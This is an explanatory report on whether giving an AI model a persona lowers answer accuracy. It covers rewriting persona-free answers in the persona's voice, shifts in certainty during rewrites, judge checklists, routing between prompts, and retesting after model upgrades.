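Luz de Araujo and colleagues come closest to testing the idea on personas. They had models answer without a persona and then revise the answer in character. As with their other remedies, only the two largest models became less sensitive to irrelevant details. Those two also kept the benefits of expert roles, which weakened across the nine models as a whole. But asking for a revision can lead the model to change the answer's content as well as its style. *Towards the "Digital Me"* (2025) describes a system with a stricter second step, which copies a person's conversational style from up to 50 past dialogues and is supposed to leave the core message unchanged. However, its first step already uses the person's profile, so the persona can still affect the content. There appears to be no published test in which the model solves the problem without any persona and then changes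 only the voice.

The rewrite can introduce errors of its own by changing how certain an answer sounds. Maya might turn "You may be able to claim this" into "Good news, you can claim this!" *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often rewriting does this. When five models rewrote scientific findings as newspaper reports, the level of certainty changed in 44% to 75% of cases. When they simplified sentences from radiology reports for patients, it changed in 13% to 27%. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise a claim's certainty as to lower it. People often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain, so some of these changes must be slight. Prompts that addressed the problem reduced it but didn't eliminate it, and always picking the most probable token made it worse.

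A model that checks the rewrite can miss such changes. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) altered one claim in each of 80 passages, for example by replacing "roughly 1.5 percent" with "exactly 1.5 percent". Four judges decided whether the meaning was the same. They saw the altered sentence first in the original passage, then in a passage with everything else reworded, and then in the reworded passage with a short checklist. The table shows how often they wrongly approved the change.

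| Judge | Original wording around it | Reworded text around it | Reworded text, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

The checklist covers factual claims, qualifications, negation, possibility, frequency, scope and causes. With it, three of the four judges caught nearly all the planted changes, a large improvement for a few lines of text. Kaliutau didn't measure how often judges using the checklist reject good rewrites. Some false alarms are likely, because GLM rejected about 10% of harmless control passages in which only the heading had changed when it used the checklist.

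Put together, a cautious version of the remedy has four steps:

1. The model answers the question without a persona.
2. A second run rewrites the answer in Maya's voice, with instructions to keep every number, condition and expression of doubt.
3. Software confirms that the numbers and dates match, and a judge compares the two versions using a checklist.
4. If either check fails, the user gets the plain answer.

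Whether the two-step method is worthwhile depends on how much the persona lowers accuracy when used in a single step. Suppose the model is 80% accurate without a persona and the rewrite spoils 2% of its right answers, leaving it 78.4% accurate. If the single-step persona lowers accuracy by 5 points, the two-step method is 3.4 points more accurate. If the single-step persona lowers accuracy by only 1 point, the company would pay about twice as much for slightly less accurate answers.

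### Using the persona for some requests, or combining answers

The app could also use Maya for greetings and reassurance and switch to plain instructions for calculations. A fixed rule, such as sending every question that contains a number to the plain prompt, takes almost no computation but will misjudge some requests. A model that sorts the requests needs an extra run and will also make mistakes. PRISM's gate was right about 69% of the time, which shows how hard the choice can be. Users may also notice when a chatty assistant suddenly turns formal. Simple rules like these seem to be untested in products, so the team should measure the whole system, including requests sent to the wrong prompt.

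Running both prompts and choosing between their answers, as the Jekyll & Hyde system does, is expensive, so the team should compare it with voting, which means running the plain prompt several times and taking the most common answer. Voting works when several runs can produce the same answer, such as the figure from a tax calculation, but not for a letter to the tax office, because every draft will be different. For most small teams, either method is hard to justify unless a mistake would be serious and the answers are short.

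### Retesting after changes

A test result applies to one model version and one prompt. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-5 nano and the newer GPT-5.4 nano the same maths prompt and used software to force the output into XML. The older model scored 86.7%. The newer one scored 29.5% because it often wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. This wasn't a persona test, but it shows that an unchanged prompt can perform much worse after a model upgrade.

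The team should rerun its test whenever the model, the system prompt or the available tools change, and whenever anyone edits the code that assembles the prompt. xAI's trouble in July 2025 began with a code change that added old instructions. The team should save the full text the model received, along with the model version, the settings and every answer. If the provider lets developers stay on one model version, the team can finish testing a new one before users see it.

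The team can run a quick set of 200 questions after every small edit. If 11% of answers flip, this set reliably detects only drops of about 6.6 points or more, so it catches broken prompts but not mild harm. The team should run the full set before each release and each change of model. It also needs some questions that it never uses while editing, because a prompt revised twenty times against the same 500 questions will fit them too well. Checking the results after every batch and stopping as soon as the persona looks good is a similar mistake. Kotawala's correction for continuous checking roughly doubles the threshold a result must pass.

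Each retest should include the prompt without a persona. The new model's default answers may have changed too, so comparing Maya only with last year's Maya would not separate the persona's effects from the upgrade's. If the new model shows its working or asks about missing income without being told to, the company can drop the parts of the persona that it added for accuracy.
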